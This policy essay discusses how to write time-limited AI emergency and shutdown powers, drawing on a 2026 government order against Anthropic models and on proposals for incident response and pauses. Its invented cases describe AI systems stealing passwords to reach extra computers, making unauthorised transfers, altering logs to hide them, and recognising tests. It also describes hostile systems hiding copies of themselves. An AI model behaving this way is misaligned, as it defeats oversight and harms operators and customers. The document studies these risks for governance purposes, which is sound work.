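The ban in the data centre bill would end when Congress passes another law. Congress can lift any statutory ban that way, so this one is close to an ordinary permanent ban. Industry would have a strong reason to press for the safeguards, which may be what the sponsors intend. But members who want no new data centres would have an equally strong reason to vote against every version of those safeguards.

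## Which lessons apply to AI, and how could an emergency provision be written?

The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models lasted 18 days, although the government never published an end date or a test for lifting it. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models because someone had shown how to bypass the models' safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. The company then trained a filter that blocked the bypass. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

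That order ended after a company repaired a known fault. Earlier emergency powers more often ended because officials no longer needed them or because published evidence showed how little they achieved. The more closely an AI emergency resembles an epidemic or a terrorist threat, the more those findings apply.

### How does an AI emergency differ?

Governments closed their Covid apps when they dismantled testing and isolation, but AI systems are becoming more capable. A fixed end date could therefore arrive when the danger is greater than at the start. Terrorism is a better comparison on this point, since that threat had no clear end either, and the British and French parliaments often made temporary counterterrorism powers permanent. Engineers can still repair a fault in one system, as they did in June, so demand for a shutdown order may fall quickly, but demand for a pause on all advanced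 AI development probably won't.

An order can also become pointless before the danger has passed, as other models improve. Anthropic objected in June that other public models could do much the same as its own. If so, withdrawing two models did little to stop hackers, and an order based on a model's abilities will lose its effect once rival models match them.

Surveillance affects many people who may not know about it, whereas a shutdown order falls on a few companies that know at once and can afford lawyers. Anthropic published its objections on the day of the order. A public shutdown order is therefore unlikely to continue unnoticed for years the way the bulk collection of phone records did. It is more likely that a company will press for a restart too early or make concessions to get one. Bove notes that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public.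 When the controls ended, the company promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release. Such a promise can continue without a renewal vote after the order that prompted it has ended.

Customers have less influence than the company. A British parliamentary committee concluded from the American restrictions that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

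In disputes over surveillance, legislators struggled to get evidence from the government, but with AI the developer usually holds the evidence. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and warns that models may behave differently when being tested. Published evidence should matter as much for AI as it did for phone records, but a law that requires only the government to publish evidence won't make developers publish theirs. Perez recommends giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the companies' evidence.

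Officials who depend on a surveillance power press the legislature to renew it, whereas hospitals and banks that depend on a switched-off AI system will press for the shutdown to end, whether or not the system is safe. An abrupt stop can also cause damage, which is why Perez compares some AI systems to process plants, where operators have to shut equipment down in sequence. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. Fallback systems would therefore help officials both to order a shutdown and to keep it in force long enough.

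Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so copies could run at many small sites that are hard to find. An order that had to continue until no copies remained might keep a law-abiding company's systems switched off forever while the copies ran elsewhere. The lesson of Australia's contact-tracing app, that a law should require deletion and an outside check, still applies to the logs and customer records that officials collect, but not to the developer's own weights, because investigators need those to find the fault.

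### What have researchers proposed?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, recommended new British emergency powers in September 2025. During a crisis, the government could obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull the levers in older laws and find them "not really attached to anything". Neither account mentions a time limit on the powers or on orders made under them. A year later, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

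Much of the other work is also about starting a response. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have each developer write a "national security case" explaining why a model is safe before releasing it. Any event that weakened one of the case's claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours so that officials could contain the danger. This design suggests that an emergency order could end once the developer had restored the weakened claim.

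China already treats AI security incidents as a class of emergency alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a response guide in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House (2026) calls for shutdown protocols and diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War "red phones".

Some researchers have studied whether a shutdown would work. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but didn't, the missing element was mostly the technical means,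 not the legal authority. Reported incidents are not a random sample, but the result suggests that a shutdown law would often fail without a duty to build a shutdown mechanism.

Gruetzemacher discusses how a response should end in more detail than most. He distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, from incidents in which an AI system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when stock markets fall. Engineers can reset the breakers quickly, and the AI systems should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Against a hostile system, he recommends that officials keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary devices, ready to restart when the restrictions are relaxed. He acknowledges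 that the surest way to prevent this would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, but doubts that any government would do so short of an existential disaster.

His rule for hostile systems sets an end condition but no date. Existing AI rules rarely include even an end condition. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully explained when a system could restart.

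### A date, or proof of safety?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to end an international limit on computing power. It rates a fixed date high on how easily everyone can tell that it has arrived and low on how well it tracks the real danger. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but the parties may disagree about whether it has gone far enough. None of the eight arms and environmental regimes that Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, states a condition that would end the whole agreement.

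People who want proof of safety object that reaching an expiry date does not show that the risk has fallen. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can also prepare a large training run for the following day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but "it also might not be enough".

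The opposite fear is that a temporary pause would never end. Finke recognises that some people may work to keep a limit in place after safe development has become possible. If the end condition were a period without AI accidents, they could even cause an accident to prevent it from being met. A popular pause would also be easy to prolong. In a September 2026 poll, half of American adults said that AI development should be paused, as Klaassen and Frazier (2026) report in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

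Finke describes an experiment that supports both sides. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Lifting a restriction after the first test would therefore have been a mistake. But a cautious examiner could always cite that result to demand another test.

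The best argument that a restriction tied to a condition needn't become permanent is that the condition can be specific and achievable. The June order ended in under three weeks because the company knew which bypass it had to block. Supporters of fixed dates can reply that a date doesn't force anyone to lift a restriction while the danger lasts, because legislators can vote to continue it. But those votes sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, as happened with the American law on sharing cyberattack information, and if a lapse led to a catastrophe, nobody could restore the law in time.

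In some circumstances, neither an end date nor a safety condition works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a country that wants to keep a hazard below a ceiling and also resume development before it loses its lead over rivals. In the model, research during a pause reduces the hazard exponentially. If the hazard starts at eight times the ceiling and halves every six months, the pause must last 18 months just to reach the ceiling, and longer to make room for the new hazards that arrive once development resumes. In one of the paper's scenarios, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months, while the lead allows only 12. An end date that preserved the lead would end the pause before the hazard was low enough, and a safety condition would extend it until after rivals had caught up. An agreement that also bound the rivals might avoid that choice.

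Finke recommends combining the two approaches. A treaty would run for five years while a new organisation worked out safety conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The end date ensures that governments make a decision, and the safety conditions give them something specific to decide on. What should happen if they can't decide remains in dispute. Letting a restriction end is easier to defend for one faulty product than for a ban on superintelligence, where a mistake might be irreversible.

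### An illustrative shutdown provision

The draft below is an illustration for an invented country with a one-chamber parliament of 200 members. No government or organisation has proposed it. It covers orders against a single AI system but does not cover a pause on AI research.

| Part | Illustrative rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing power | The technology minister may order a company to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system that is causing serious harm or is likely to do so within days. The power has no expiry date, but companies must install and rehearse the switch. | An unrelated dispute could otherwise remove the power just before an emergency |
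| Short-lived order | Each order ends after 7 days. It must name the fault, and the minister may let essential users keep a restricted version. | The order ends if nobody acts |
| Early approval | Parliament may extend the order to day 30 by a simple majority. | Ministers have to defend it while the facts are fresh |
| Rising majority | Renewal needs a simple majority on day 30, 60 percent on day 90, and two-thirds on day 180 and every 90 days after that. At least half the members must vote. | A long order needs support beyond the governing party, and few members attended some British renewal debates |
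| No repeat orders | The minister needs new evidence to issue another order over the same fault. | Ministers could otherwise avoid the votes |
| Restart test | The order states how rarely the fault may recur. An independent panel has ten days to test each repair under realistic conditions. If the repair passes, the order ends at once. | The company knows what it has to do |
| Published evidence | The minister publishes reasons within 48 hours, then monthly reports on test results, exemptions and harm from the shutdown. The company must give the panel its logs. | Secret evidence helped weak powers to survive |
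| Data deadline | The government deletes its copies of logs and customer records within 30 days of the order's end and may not use them for anything else. | Police sought Covid data for other purposes |
| Equipment deadline | Officials remove any monitoring equipment they added within 90 days of the order's end, and an auditor checks this and the deletion. | Equipment left in place makes it easy to restart the monitoring |

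The number of runs the restart test needs depends on how low a fault rate the panel wants to show. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent test runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* runs without the fault, the panel can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that a fault occurs in fewer than one task in 1,000, the panel needs about 3,000 runs without the fault.

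### A fault fixed in a week

Quill, an invented AI agent, writes software for several thousand companies. On day 0 its developer finds that Quill has been stealing customers' passwords to access extra computers, and reports this to the government. The minister orders a suspension but lets 12 hospitals keep a version with no internet access, because they use Quill to manage their medicine stocks. The order requires the developer to show that the fault occurs in fewer than one task in 1,000.

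The minister publishes the reasons on day 2. On day 3 engineers trace the fault to a recent update that rewarded Quill for finishing tasks even without permission. They restore the previous version, and customers change their passwords. The panel runs 3,000 tasks between days 4 and 6 and finds no thefts. The order ends on the morning of day 7, a few hours before parliament is due to vote.

On day 20, detectives ask the ministry for Quill's logs, which contain evidence of fraud by one customer. The ministry has to refuse, so the detectives seek a warrant for the customer's own records. The ministry deletes its copies of the logs by day 37 and removes its monitoring equipment by day 97.

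The draft handles this incident well, but parliament never votes on the order. A minister could issue a series of six-day orders against different systems on weak grounds without facing a vote. The pattern would be visible in the published reasons, but the draft would not require anyone to act on it. The draft also does not cover private bargains. If Quill's developer had agreed to let the ministry inspect all its future products in return for a quick test, that agreement would have continued after day 97.

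### A fault that nobody can resolve

Tern, another invented system, moves money and checks for fraud at several large banks, which use it for about a million tasks a day. Because the stakes are higher, the order allows the fault to recur in no more than one task in a million.

| Day | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A bank finds that Tern has made unauthorised transfers and altered its own logs to hide them. The minister orders a full shutdown, and the banks return to older software. | Tern is off until day 7 |
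| 7 | Parliament votes 151 to 30 to continue. | Off until day 30 |
| 30 | The panel finds altered logs in 3 of 1,000 tests of a repaired version. Parliament votes 124 to 58. | Off until day 90 |
| 75 | A second repair produces no altered logs in 5,000 tests. | Too few tests to pass |
| 90 | Parliament votes 115 to 70, or 62 percent. | Off until day 180 |
| 110 | A copy of Tern that thieves took before the order appears on servers abroad. | The order cannot reach it |
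| 150 | A third repair passes three million tests, but researchers find that Tern can often recognise a test. | The panel refuses to certify it |
| 180 | Parliament votes 112 to 73, or 61 percent. | The order ends |

The 5,000 clean runs on day 75 don't rule out a fault in 0.06 percent of tasks, or 600 a day at the banks. Three million runs would be enough if Tern behaved the same way in tests as at work, but it can recognise tests, so no number of ordinary runs would rule out a fault. The restart test works for a fault that engineers understand, like Quill's, but not for a system that may be deceiving its examiners.

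On day 180, the vote to renew the order falls short of the rising majority required, and a dangerous system is switched back on. A party with 15 members votes against renewal because the government won't build a railway in its region. With their support, the motion would have passed by 127 to 58, or 69 percent. A simple-majority rule would have kept the order in force, but it would also have let a government with a secure majority renew a weak order for years.

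The two-thirds rule may be ineffective, since the 112 members who want Tern off could pass a separate act by simple majority the next day. Putting the rule in the constitution would prevent that, but might leave the government with no lawful way to act in a genuine emergency.

The deadline for deleting data requires the ministry to destroy its copies of the logs by day 210, even though they contain some of the best evidence of how an AI system deceived its operators. An exception for safety research would preserve those copies, but it could also become a savings clause with no end date.

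The drafters could reverse the default and keep a system off until it passed the restart test, even if parliament voted against renewal. That would have kept Tern off, but the panel could then keep any system off for years by asking for better tests. The drafters could instead let Tern run after day 180 in a restricted mode, checking for fraud without access to accounts. This would limit the harm from a mistake in either direction, provided that Tern followed the restrictions even when it detected no test.
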